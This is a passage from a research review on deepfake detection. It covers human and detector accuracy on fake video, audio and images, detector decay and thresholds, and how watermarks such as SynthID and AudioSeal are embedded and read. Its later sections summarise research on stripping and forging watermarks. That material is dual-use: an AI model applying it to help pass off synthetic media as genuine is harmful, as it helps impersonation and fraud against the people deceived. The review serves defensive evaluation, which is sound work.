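### What people can see and hear

Shykula and colleagues also asked about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge silent five-second clips as real or fake, 30 per session. The volunteers correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes in DF26, compared with 74.5% in Celeb-DF++ and 69.8% in DeepSpeak 2.0. They correctly identified 76.0% of DF26's real clips, about the same as in the other two collections.

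The volunteers called 52.6% of fake clips and 24.0% of real clips "fake", so they could still distinguish them to some extent. The paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is therefore too strong for these results as a whole. It does fit one generator, LTX 2.3, because volunteers called 25.2% of its first-frame clips fake, almost the same rate as for real footage.

Detectors did comparatively well on those clips, and three detectors had AUROCs of 79.5% to 83.8%. The pattern reversed for Grok Imagine. People caught 76.5% of its clips, while no detector trained on the 2019 data reached an AUROC above 66.5%. This mismatch fits Segna and colleagues' results, so a human reviewer and a detector should each catch some fakes that the other misses. However, a reviewer on a live call has less time to look than these volunteers, who could replay each clip up to ten times.

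Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to judge still images of faces from five generators dating from 2020 to 2025. Accuracy depended heavily on the generator, but newer generators were not always harder for people. A new design can introduce its own visible flaws. In the study's sample, more than half of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, had unnaturally smooth skin, while none from the 2020 generator did.

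Guo and colleagues then trained participants to spot such flaws. Accuracy improved in most conditions, and it had not dropped significantly among the 342 people who took another test five months later. Earlier studies of training had mixed results, and one found almost no benefit. Teaching people the flaws of one generator usually helped more than teaching general signs, which suggests that human skill can also go out of date when generators change. The images showed invented people, so the results apply more to fake profile photos than to impersonation of someone the viewer knows.

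People may do worse with voices, especially at telling who is speaking. CITRIS's *UC Berkeley team combats deepfakes with data-driven solution* describes a study by Barrington, Farid and the vision scientist Emily Cooper. Listeners recognized a synthetic voice as synthetic about 60% of the time. When they heard a clone next to a real recording, they noticed that the two were not the same person only about 20% of the time. Tang and Groh's listeners, in the study described earlier, were more skeptical of clones, but also of genuine pairs. A parent who gets a frightening call mostly wonders whether the caller is their child, and the Berkeley listeners did worse at judging identity than at judging whether a voice was synthetic.

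### Whether release date matters

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) tested a detector trained on face swaps against 21 generators from 2016 to 2024. Biswas expected something like a decline with each new generation, as would happen if better generators steadily erased their traces, but did not find one. The detector did somewhat worse on newer generators, with a correlation of −0.30 between release date and AUROC, which is weak evidence with only 21 generators.

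The main analysis concerned calibration error, the gap between the probability a detector reports and how often it is right. If a detector gives every clip in a batch a 90% probability of being fake and only half are fake, its error on that batch is 40 points. Calibration error rose slightly with release date, but the correlation dropped from +0.30 to +0.01 after Biswas controlled for AUROC.

The analysis rules out, as far as a sample of 21 generators can, a large penalty for newer generators beyond the loss of AUROC. It doesn't show that detectors don't decay, because decay lowers AUROC, and holding AUROC fixed removes the main way a generator's age could hurt detection.

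The detector's AUROC stayed between 81.5% and 94.8% on six face-swap tools dating from 2016 to 2023, and two of the 2023 tools scored above 93%. On Wav2Lip, a lip-sync tool from 2019, it was 47.0%. The type of manipulation mattered much more than the tool's age, which fits the suspicion that portrait animation caused much of the drop in the DeepSpeak experiment. However, Biswas's list ends in 2024, before any of the generators in DF26.

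*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of time more directly. It orders 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 by release date and divides them into nine groups of four. At each step, a detector trains on every group so far and is then tested on the next, unseen group. This imitates a developer who retrains regularly but always encounters some generators before training on them. The best baseline detector averaged an AUROC of 94.2% on the next group.

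The losses came in two noticeable drops. The smaller one occurred when the next group of generators included the first latent diffusion models, from late 2021, and the larger one when it included Stable Diffusion, from 2022. Both drops coincided with a new type of generator, and between them the detectors performed fairly well on new releases of familiar types. This evidence suggests that detectors decline irregularly, so one could appear to work well for a year and then fail within weeks.

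Training methods also matter. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, an overlapping team, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), raised the average AUROC on the next group to 97.4% without adding newer data. They trained for longer and repeatedly compressed the training images, much as social media platforms do. Some of the apparent decay in weaker detectors is therefore due to poor training.

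Those averages come from whole generated images, not from faces or video, and the newest generators in the benchmark date from August 2024. A benchmark score reflects the generator versions that existed when the dataset was built (*AIGI-26*, 2026). *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that recall on images that circulated online fell substantially between early 2023 and late 2025, while the false-positive rate stayed fairly stable.

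### When only the threshold is wrong

A detector can miss many fakes at a fixed threshold while still scoring almost all of them above real images. Miyachi and Uys tested their image detector on the 36 generators in *AI-GenBench* with a fixed threshold of 0.5. On LaMa, a tool that fills in part of a photograph, AUROC was 98%, but the detector caught only 41% of the fakes. Most of each picture was genuine, so the missed fakes scored just below the threshold but still above nearly all real images. Lowering the threshold for such images would recover most of the missed fakes.

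Biswas fitted a formula on familiar face swaps to convert the detector's raw scores into calibrated probabilities, then applied it unchanged to all 21 generators. The average calibration error was about 3 points where the detector's AUROC was above 85%, but 45 points where AUROC was below 60%. About 100 labeled frames from the new generator were enough to reduce that error to 3–5 points.

Recalibration is easy, but it cannot improve a detector's ability to tell real frames from fake ones, which requires new training. On one generator the detector had an AUROC of 52%. After recalibration its probabilities were accurate, but they were nearly the same for every frame, so they could not help someone decide whether a particular call was fake.

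Biswas also found a warning sign that needs no labels. When the detector's scores on a batch of clips are unusually uncertain, the clips tend to come from a generator that it handles badly. The AUROC for identifying generators with high calibration error this way was 99%. A bank could use this signal to notice a new generator, but only if it could first group suspicious calls by generator, because each batch in the test contained fakes from only one.

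### Retraining as a routine

Computing power doesn't seem to be the obstacle to keeping detectors up to date as new generators arrive. In *AI-GenBench*, training the largest detector through all nine steps took about 26 hours on one workstation.

Training only on the newest data does, however, make a detector less accurate on older generators. In *Generalized Design Choices*, a smaller detector's average AUROC on past generators was 92% when it was retrained on all the data and 82% when it was trained only on the latest group. Keeping a shrinking sample from each older generator prevented most of this loss. On average, this method used 43% as much computing as full retraining, and it lowered AUROC on the next group by less than one point.

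Fresh examples of fakes are scarce, and Miyachi and Uys describe a way to buy them. They work for BitMind, which sells deepfake detection, and were evaluating their own product. The product's training draws on an open competition on Bittensor, a network that pays participants for their contributions. Some participants run current generators and earn more when their output fools the detectors. Others submit detectors, and the best one in each round wins the whole reward. BitMind builds its product on the winning detectors and the accumulated fakes.

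To test whether this keeps the product current, the company ran versions of it from different dates on the same set of recent fakes and matched real media. It had not trained the November 2025 version on output from the generators in the test, but it had trained the later versions on other output from the same generator families.

| Copy of the BitMind detector | AUROC on images | AUROC on video |
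| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| January 2026 | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| April 2026 | 90.2% | 93.6% |

Each update helped, though the detector's design may also have changed between copies, so newer data may not explain all of the improvement. In the first row, a detector trained on a wide range of recent fakes still reached 86% on video from unfamiliar generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. That is far better than most of the detectors in DF26, whose training data ended in 2019. The comparison is loose because the test clips differ, but it suggests that tests of detectors with old, narrow training data overstate how much decay is unavoidable.

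The company also ran the April copy on fakes that participants had generated in late June and early July 2026. That copy caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos, with little change from week to week. However, the test covered only three weeks, and the fakes came from the same competition that supplies the training data. The test also included no real media, so it gives no false-positive rate. This matters because the same detector caught only 24% of fakes in a collection of circulating videos from 2024 when the company limited false positives to 1%.

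### What decay consists of

A detector may do worse on new fakes because its threshold is misplaced, its training data is out of date, or the fakes contain too few detectable traces. Each cause shows up differently in tests and has a different fix.

| Cause | What a test shows | Repair | Clearest laboratory case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misplaced threshold | AUROC stays high while recall or false positives shift | About 100 labeled frames | LaMa images, with 98% AUROC and 41% recall |
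| Stale training data | AUROC falls, then returns after retraining | Thousands of clips of about 100 people | DeepSpeak 2.0, from 90.2% back to 99.8% |
| Vanishing traces | AUROC stays low after ample retraining | None within passive detection | None yet; Kling 3.0 and first-frame clips are candidates |

Outdated training data explains most of the drop in detector performance in these experiments, including nearly all of the drop on DeepSpeak and much of the drop on DF26 for Grok Imagine, Veo and Wan 2.6. Threshold problems are common and easy to fix, but a bank that never tests its detector on new fakes won't notice them.

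The evidence that traces are vanishing is weak so far. Neither of the two candidates has been tested against a detector trained on thousands of clips from the right generator. People's trouble with LTX clips isn't evidence either, because detectors found traces in them that people missed. Still, Richings and colleagues say their most significant assumption is that fakes will continue to contain features a machine can learn, and they accept that this may stop being true as generators improve.

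Even if that assumption holds for years, retraining always starts after someone has collected examples. A fraudster who uses a new type of tool in its first weeks faces a detector that hasn't been trained on its output, and one with a private tool may keep that advantage for much longer. An open competition like BitMind's can shorten the delay for public generators, but it can't supply clips from private ones. The obvious next test for Kling 3.0 is to train a detector on a few thousand of its clips, which researchers could do only with clips whose terms allow it.

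## Tests of detectors on fakes found in circulation

Compared with laboratory clips, fakes posted online are much closer to what a newsroom or platform has to judge. By the time a researcher collects one, a platform has usually shrunk and recompressed it. Someone may also have added captions or music, or altered only one face in a crowd, and the speech may be in any language.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared political images from social media with images from standard research datasets. About 87% of the social media images were only 480p or 720p, and the fine pixel patterns of the real images as well as the fakes differed substantially from those in the datasets. A detector trained on such datasets can therefore flag real posts as fake, as well as miss fakes, because its training included no similar images.

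Tests on fakes found in circulation are more realistic but less certain. When a detector fails on one, researchers usually can't retrain it on the generator that made the fake, because they don't know which generator that was. They also have to decide for themselves which items are fake, and they drop the ones they can't settle, which are probably among the hardest.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possibly AI-made in 2024. The items came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free checking site aimed first at journalists and fact-checkers, and from posts on X that other users had marked as suspect. They span 88 websites and 52 languages, although almost 79% of the material is in English.

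Seven people labeled the items, mostly by tracing original sources and fact-checks and by looking for known signs of generation. Audio was harder to label because a skilled human mimic can sound like a clone. When sources didn't show whether a recording was real, the team labeled it fake only if it had another sign of fakery and at least two commercial detectors rated it fake. This rule biases the results in favor of commercial audio detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge.

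They first tested nine open-source detectors as released. The detectors' AUROCs were 87% to 100% on the data from their original publications, but 43% to 63% on the new collection. The paper reports average falls of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. These are relative falls from nearly perfect scores, so most of the detectors end up close to guessing. The video figure looks too high, because the paper's own scores give a fall of about 41%.

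| Medium | Best open-source AUROC, as released | Best open-source AUROC, retrained | Best commercial AUROC | Recall of that commercial tool | Its false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 63% | 82% | 79% | 77% | about 21% |
| Audio | 58% | 92% | 93% | 84% | about 7% |
| Images | 56% | 56% | 90% | 71% | about 1% |

The paper does not give false-positive rates for the commercial tools, but they can be calculated from precision, recall and the numbers of real and fake items. It gives two different AUROCs, 73% and 55%, for one retrained image detector, so the table uses the better of the other two detectors.

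The team retrained the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector recovered to 82%, well short of the 99.8% that retraining achieved on DeepSpeak 2.0 in the laboratory. One likely reason is that the team had far fewer examples of a much wider variety of fakes. Some of the fakes may also have had few detectable traces left, but nobody can check this without knowing which generators made them.

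The commercial results cover 22 models from seven companies, in the versions available in December 2024. None of the models reached 90% accuracy. Performance also varied a lot between tools, and the second-best video tool caught only 47% of fakes. Contracts kept the companies' names out of the report, so buyers can't use the results to choose a product.

Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but they did not test any. They inferred the figure from a check in which the team's leader reviewed a tenth of the labels and disagreed on 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images. The estimate is rough because two labelers can agree and both be wrong. The labelers could also search the web for the original footage, while a detector has only the file, so the figure reflects what people achieve with access to sources and is weak evidence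 of how well they judge by eye or ear.

Detectors were 31% less accurate on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and this remained a weakness after retraining. Retrained audio detectors were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English and 18% less accurate on clips with background music. The music mostly made detectors miss fakes, so an impostor can make a fake harder to detect by adding music.

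These findings all cover fakes from 2024 and tools from the end of that year. Chandra and colleagues plan to relax the restrictions on access to the collection in May 2027, because they expect generators to have advanced far beyond it by then.

### Political fakes in 2025

In September 2025, Lin and colleagues tested 15 detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from the Political Deepfakes Incident Database, which collects mostly American cases from 2018 onward. Twelve detectors came from academic research and three from a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The best AUROC was 75% on images and 74% on video. Two of the three DARPA detectors tended to rate real images as more suspicious than fake ones. These detectors had been trained on a narrow range of older generators, and the program has ended.

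Paid tools ranked images much better. Four of the nine had AUROCs between 94% and 96%, but at their standard settings they accepted between 5.5% and 18.5% of the fake images as real. On video, the best of three commercial tools, Hive Moderation, had an AUROC of 78% and accepted 66% of the fakes. OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked for a probability, did better, with an AUROC of 85%, but still accepted 37% of the fake videos. Lin and colleagues suspect that paid general-purpose models benefit from looking things up online. If so, GPT-5 may have recognized some fakes that fact-checkers had already exposed, which would not help it detect new ones.

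Accuracy is misleading here because most of the collection is fake. Someone who called everything fake would have been right about 86% of the images and 82% of the videos. Four commercial image tools beat those rates, but no commercial video tool did. The scores imply only 32 real images and 32 real videos, although the paper's text gives 18 and 27. With 32, a single misjudged clip moves the false-positive rate by three percentage points, so small differences between tools mean little.

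The labels also make some tools look worse than they are. Lin and colleagues counted photoshopped pictures, memes and cartoons as fake, so a tool designed to detect AI generation is marked wrong when it doesn't flag an ordinary Photoshop edit, even though it worked as designed. This distinction matters less to platforms, which want to catch misleading images however they were made.

The best AUROC for a commercial video detector was 79% in the 2024 collection and 78% in this one. The two tests used different videos, and the second included only three commercial tools, so this is weak evidence that commercial video detection had stopped improving. The results are better evidence against the vendors' advertising. Lin and colleagues note that several companies claim accuracy above 98%, while four of the image tools they tested scored below 65%.

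### Thresholds fixed in advance

A tool that ranks images well and still accepts many fakes has a badly placed threshold. Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, measured how much this matters for audio, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. For the ten invented clips used earlier, a threshold of 50 gave 75% precision and 60% recall, so F1 is 67%. One can also calculate F1 for the real clips, by treating "real" as the category to detect, and then average the two F1 scores.

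Research on fake audio usually reports the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes a detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test recordings are fake, but a bank or platform has to choose its threshold before it knows which of the recordings it receives are fake.

Schäfer and Steinebach tested five open-source detectors trained on laboratory data on celebrity clips collected from social media for a 2022 dataset. The best detector had an F1 of 91% at the equal-error threshold and 65% at a default threshold of 50% probability. The paper's figures are consistent only if the 91% is F1 for real recordings alone and the 65% is the average for real and fake ones. The average at the equal-error threshold is about 89%, so the drop is slightly smaller than it looks.

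Two other thresholds, tuned on laboratory recordings, gave 78% and 88%. The loss from fixing a threshold in advance therefore ranged from almost nothing to about 24 points, and a user can't tell how large it will be without labeled recordings like those the detector will be used on. A vendor's accuracy figure has the same weakness if the vendor picked the threshold after seeing the test scores or tuned it on recordings unlike the customer's.

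Adjusting the threshold did not make the detectors accurate on SocialDF, a newer collection taken mostly from Instagram. The lowest equal error rate was about 38%, meaning that the best detector misjudged 38% of the fakes and 38% of the real recordings even when its threshold was set using the correct labels. With a 50% threshold and whole recordings, all three detectors in that comparison labeled every recording real. Incorrect labels may explain some of these errors. SocialDF contains video deepfakes, and Schäfer and Steinebach extracted the sound from them, so a video with a swapped face and a genuine voice would count as fake audio.

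AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold, but averaging it across sources can overstate how well a detector handles a mixture of them. Suppose a detector scores fakes at 40 and real clips at 20 on one platform, and fakes at 90 and real clips at 60 on another. Its AUROC is 100% on each platform but only 75% on both together, because real clips from the second platform score higher than fakes from the first. Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues (2026), in *When AUC Misleads*, found across seven datasets that averaging separate AUROCs consistently overstated performance on the combined data.

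### Ordinary image processing

Fakes found in circulation have already been compressed and resized, so it is hard to tell how much each step affects detection. When Lin and colleagues recompressed, blurred and rotated the fakes they had collected, most detectors' AUROCs changed by less than a tenth, probably because earlier processing had already degraded them.

Despite its title, *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested six open-source detectors on fakes the researchers made themselves with two face-swap tools. Both researchers work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company. The best detector had an AUROC of 95.5% on unaltered fakes from one of the tools, SimSwap. That fell to 85.5% after moderate JPEG compression, to 77.7% after processing with a face-enhancement tool, and to 38.6%, worse than guessing, after the researchers shrank the fakes to 128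 pixels.

However, Pirogov and Artemev processed only the fakes. This reasonably models a fraudster preparing an image to get past an identity check, but platforms compress real and fake images alike. One-sided processing can even help a detector. Another of the six improved from 79.7% to 88.1% after compression, presumably because only the fakes had been compressed.

*Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that came closer to real use in some respects. The organizers generated clips with 13 recent models and matched them to real videos from 21 sources, including social media, dashcams and lectures. Twelve teams made over 600 submissions. The teams never saw the test clips, and their software had to label each one real or generated, so they had to set their thresholds in advance. The top detectors did well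 on unaltered clips, and surprisingly well on unfamiliar generators. Their performance dropped noticeably after common edits such as recompression, resizing and filming a screen with a webcam. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* reports a similar contest for degraded images, with 337 participants and 57 final submissions.

### Government evaluations

Governments have begun their own tests but have so far published more about the designs than the results. The US standards agency, NIST, describes its 2026 evaluation on its *GenAI* page. NIST starts with AI-generated faces of people who don't exist, then swaps faces and bodies, changes the surroundings, and alters the images to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to people. The page cites a performance drop of 45–50% between academic tests and operational use. That matches what Chandra and colleagues found for open-source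 detectors as released, but would be too pessimistic for the better commercial tools.

In the United Kingdom, the Home Office and several partners have built a framework that tests detection tools on impersonation, fraud and non-consensual sexual images. The results were still to come when the UK Government published *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* in February 2026. The Home Office has also launched a Deepfake Detection Challenge for 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK tackles threat of generative AI with new Deepfake Detection Challenge*. Published scores would be most useful if they came with product names and false-positive rates at thresholds fixed beforehand. The independent studies have only partly done this.

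### What these error rates permit

The reliability of a detector's verdict depends on the medium and on whether the verdict is "real" or "fake." Suppose a fact-checker thinks a file is equally likely to be real or fake and runs the best commercial tool from the 2024 tests on it.

| Medium | Chance that it is fake if the tool flags it | Chance that it is fake if the tool passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
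| Video | 79% | 23% |
| Audio | 93% | 15% |
| Images | 98% | 23% |

At this level of accuracy, the tools are useful for triage. A newsroom that receives a hundred suspicious files can examine the flagged ones first, and a false alarm only wastes some time. It should not discard the files that pass, since a fake has a fair chance of passing. The figures also apply only to material like that of 2024, and would be worse for a new type of generator.

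Detectors can also support an expert who has other evidence. The labeling rule for audio in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* is a reasonable example to follow, because it required agreement between two detectors as well as an independent reason to doubt the recording. TrueMedia, now based at Georgetown University, similarly promises on its *Tools* page that a person checks every decision a model makes.

Automatic blocking is much harder to justify. The best video tool wrongly flagged about a fifth of the real videos in the 2024 collection. Somebody had already found those videos suspicious, so the rate on ordinary uploads is probably lower. But fakes are also far rarer among ordinary uploads, so most of the blocked videos would be genuine. A stricter threshold would block fewer genuine videos but miss more fakes, as BitMind's low recall on circulating videos at 1% false positives showed. Wrongly deleting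 a candidate's speech also does more harm than an unnecessary callback from a bank.

A detector's score also can't prove that a particular recording is fake. To interpret the score, a court or an editor would need the tool's error rate on material with the same language, compression and kind of generator, and nobody has measured that rate for a file of unknown origin. A false flag would also help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording. Tracing the original footage is slower, but it can settle whether a recording is genuine.

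## How watermarks work and how they survive attack

Watermarking largely avoids the problem of unknown error rates because a company that embeds a watermark can test its detector on a huge number of unmarked files and choose a false-positive rate in advance. But the method only works if someone embeds the watermark and it survives whatever happens to the file afterward.

### Embedding a mark in a picture

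Google's SynthID is the best-documented watermark in wide use. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced it as two neural networks trained together, one to add the mark and one to find it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. An encoder makes a slightly altered copy of a finished picture, and the training software applies a random edit to that copy, such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. A decoder then has to tell the result from an unmarked picture with the same kind of edit. Each round adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, within a limit on how far the encoder may change the picture. The encoder gradually learns to make changes that people don't notice and ordinary edits don't destroy.

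The encoder can also hide a payload, a string of bits that might identify the company whose generator made the picture. The version Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. A secret key can control how the system turns a message into those bits, which makes it harder for an outsider to forge a valid payload. A stronger mark survives more edits and carries more bits but is easier to see. Google DeepMind (2024) extended the method to video by marking every frame.

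### Deciding whether a mark is present

Suppose a company hides the same secret 16 bits in every picture it generates. The decoder reads 16 bits from any picture, marked or not. On an unmarked picture the bits are essentially random, so each has a 1/2 chance of matching the secret. Of the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible readings, 1 matches in all 16 places, 16 match in exactly 15 and 120 match in exactly 14. If the company flags every picture with at least 14 matches, its false-positive rate is therefore 137/65,536, or about 0.2%.

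Edits make the decoder misread some bits of a marked picture, which lowers recall:

| Chance of reading each bit correctly | Marked pictures flagged (14 or more matches) |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

When the decoder reads only 50% of the bits correctly, the mark is gone, because the decoder does no better than guessing. A longer payload tolerates more damage. With 136 bits, requiring 87 matches keeps false positives below 0.1%, and a picture whose bits the decoder reads with 75% accuracy still passes more than 99% of the time.

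The calculation assumes a single known payload. If the company gave each of 1,000 customers a random 16-bit code and accepted a match with any code, it would flag about 88% of unmarked pictures. SynthID has a separate score for whether a mark is present, so it can detect one without comparing payloads.

Gowal and colleagues warn that real decoders also don't produce fair coin flips on unmarked pictures, so the formula can give the wrong false-positive rate. They recommend scoring a large set of unmarked pictures instead. The p-value of a new picture is (1 + the number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (1 + the size of the set). If 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high, the p-value is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. The system can also abstain when a picture looks unlike both the marked and the unmarked examples. The false-positive guarantee holds only while new pictures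 resemble the set, and even a small rate can produce many errors across many requests. Voss (2026), in *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content*, reports over a million detection requests a day across Google's services.

### Marks in speech

AudioSeal, an open scheme from Meta, applies the same approach to sound. One network adds a faint signal to a recording, and a second is trained jointly with it to detect that signal. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024), which introduced AudioSeal, describes a detector that scores each time-step instead of the whole recording, so it can locate a single cloned sentence inside a genuine speech. The basic mark shows only that a signal is present, but an extended version adds bits that identify the model or version.

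The signal is hard to hear because of auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones close to it in pitch and time. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a training penalty, based on masking, that favors putting the signal where the speech covers it.

### Marks built into generation

SynthID for images and AudioSeal mark finished media, while other schemes add the mark during generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into a picture step by step. The operator can use a secret key to choose starting noise that looks random to everyone else. To read the mark, the key holder runs the process backward from the picture to estimate the starting noise, then compares the estimate with the pattern the key produces.

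Watermarks of this type need not reduce image quality, but they can make a generator's output less varied. Reading them takes more computation, and each depends on a particular model. Google chose to watermark finished images instead, so that one detector could cover all its current and future generators.

A third approach changes the generator's weights so that everything it produces contains the watermark. Meta's Stable Signature does this for images, and *P2Mark* (2025) presents a version for speech.

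### Removal experiments

Ordinary edits now rarely defeat the best image watermarks. Gowal and colleagues edited 10,000 photographs in 30 common ways, with the detection threshold set for 0.1% false positives. The partner version of SynthID detected the watermark 99.98% of the time, and 99.7% of the time when each edit was applied at its harshest setting. The best of seven rival schemes reached 83% in the harsher test. These are Google's own results, on the kinds of edits it trains SynthID to withstand.

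Researchers at the University of Waterloo built UnMarker, a tool for removing watermarks without knowing the marking scheme. It worked more than half the time on marks including SynthID and Stable Signature, according to the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. A second Waterloo release, *Watermarks cannot defend against deepfakes* (2025), states that any AI image watermark can be removed. Later tests don't support that claim for UnMarker. In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight schemes that hide bits, and the decoders still read 92% of the bits correctly on average.

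Cao and colleagues' own method did much better. It lowered average accuracy on the same schemes from 99.8% to 53.1%, close to guessing, and had the highest average picture-quality score of the methods they compared. They had no access to the detectors and used no knowledge of the schemes.

They also tried nine removal methods on SynthID, using 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3. Eight worked on every picture, and the ninth worked on none. Picture quality after successful removal ranged from 1.21 to 3.87 on the team's combined score (higher is better), depending on the method. A milder setting of the team's own method also worked every time, with a typical pixel error of about 5% of the brightness range. An art buyer might object to that much error, but someone glancing at a fake on a phone probably wouldn't.

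These all-or-nothing results call for caution because the team read the mark by asking Google's Gemini chatbot. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) found that Gemini seemed to repeat its answer about the first file in a chat for every later one, and Google soon said it had fixed the fault. If the researchers checked each method's pictures in a single chat before the fix, one answer could have decided all 20. However, the method that failed belongs to a type that Gowal and colleagues had prepared SynthID for, so the pattern is probably real. Even then, 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

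Some watermarks that appear to have been removed can still be recovered. In the experiments in *PGID* (2026), a removal attack on marks built into the starting noise left almost none of them detectable by the standard reading method. For one scheme, however, the share of correct bits fell to about 0%, rather than the 50% expected if the attack had scrambled them. The attack had flipped the bits, and a better reading method recovered nearly all of the marks. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a video scheme, where one rival method left 17% of bits correct, so flipping every bit would make 83% correct. Operators can therefore catch some altered files by updating the detector later, although the attackers in these tests had not adapted to the improved readers.

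Speech watermarks look weaker than image watermarks. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SweepMark*, attacked four schemes and succeeded 92% of the time on one set of recordings and 96% on another. Speech-recognition software could still recognize most of the words. The attack in *ScrambleMark* (2026) evaded the watermarks of commercial speech systems, and listeners who heard the original first gave the altered speech an average quality rating of 4.17, 2.4 times the rating for an earlier attack. *KeyBound* (2026) proposes a defensive scheme but also reports training a remover that cut detection of the scheme's own watermark to 2% with no audible damage.

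Watermarks can also disappear by accident. *P2Mark* reports that AudioSeal and two other schemes all did poorly after white noise was added or high frequencies were filtered out. Telephone lines often cut high frequencies too, so a watermark in a cloned voice may not survive an ordinary call. AudioSeal's developers, by contrast, reported near-perfect detection across a wide range of edits, which suggests that results depend heavily on which edits are tested.

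### Forged marks

Forgery, the spoofing described earlier, adds a generator's mark to media the generator didn't make. A scheme that resists removal can still fail against forgery. In *PGID*'s experiments, the baseline schemes accepted nearly 100% of forged pictures as marked. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review, cites an audit of marks in one family of image generators, where an outsider could imitate the mark from a single marked picture. The image schemes in these tests are mostly academic, and there is less evidence about SynthID. In April 2026, a developer claimed he could insert SynthID's mark as well as strip it. Google denied that the tool could systematically remove marks, according to techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*.

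Tying the mark to the content makes forgery harder. KeyBound's mark depends on both a key and the recording it marks. When the researchers copied marks from one recording to another, the detector accepted 4% of them, compared with 100% with that feature switched off. Gowal and colleagues train SynthID toward the same goal. They also suggest accepting a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint of an image the generator produced. A forged mark on a genuine photograph would then fail, but the company would have to keep fingerprints of billions of pictures, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows.

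Forged marks can mislead passive detectors too. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) describes synthetic-speech detectors that learned to rely on a watermark because the fakes in their training data carried one. They were more likely to accept a fake once the mark was removed, and to call a real voice synthetic once the mark was added. As more companies watermark their output, developers of passive detectors will have to keep watermarks from becoming a clue in their training data.

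A genuine picture can also test positive when no one has forged it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's tool labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The detector may have been wrong, or someone may have used an AI editing feature. Google marks photographs that users alter with some of its editing tools, so a positive result can mean a tidied background rather than an invented event. Conversely, an edited picture can test negative, because some edits are too small to mark and detect, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025).

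### Who marks, and who can read the marks

Google has watermarked images since August 2023. Gowal and colleagues counted more than 10 billion watermarked images and video frames in October 2025. A year later the total was over 180 billion items, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). Several other companies have joined since May 2026.

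| Maker | Mark in its output | Can Google's public detector read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID in images, video and audio | Yes |
| OpenAI | SynthID in images, with signed provenance | Yes |
| NVIDIA | SynthID in its Cosmos models | Yes |
| Kakao | SynthID | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | SynthID, announced in May 2026 | Not on Google's list of named partners |
| Apple | SynthID | "Soon" |
| Midjourney, Kling, Stable Diffusion | No SynthID | No |

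The partner list comes from Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, and the details for NVIDIA, OpenAI and ElevenLabs come from *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI* (2026). The last row is based on gen-ai.news' *Google Opens SynthID AI Detection to the Public* (2026), which wrongly puts OpenAI's images in the same group. ElevenLabs matters most for impersonation because it sells voice cloning.

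Companies outside the SynthID group may use their own watermarks that Google's detector can't read. Meta and Microsoft have both published watermarking models, but when Gowal and colleagues wrote, Meta had no public tool for checking its watermarks. Of the seven video generators in the DF26 tests, only Google's Veo comes from a company in the SynthID group.

Detectors have become easier to access. The first SynthID Detector, in 2025, had a waitlist (Thomson, Doyuran and Burgess, 2025, *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*). Google opened it to everyone on October 7, 2026, according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026). Public detectors let an attacker test whether a removal worked. But keeping detectors private would add little protection now, since Cao and colleagues and Ding and colleagues designed their attacks to work without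 querying a detector.

A negative result still means very little. According to rgb.ir, OpenAI's documentation warns that "not detected" doesn't mean a person made the file. Ziv (2026) worries in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools will create false confidence in whatever passes.

### Generators whose marks can be switched off

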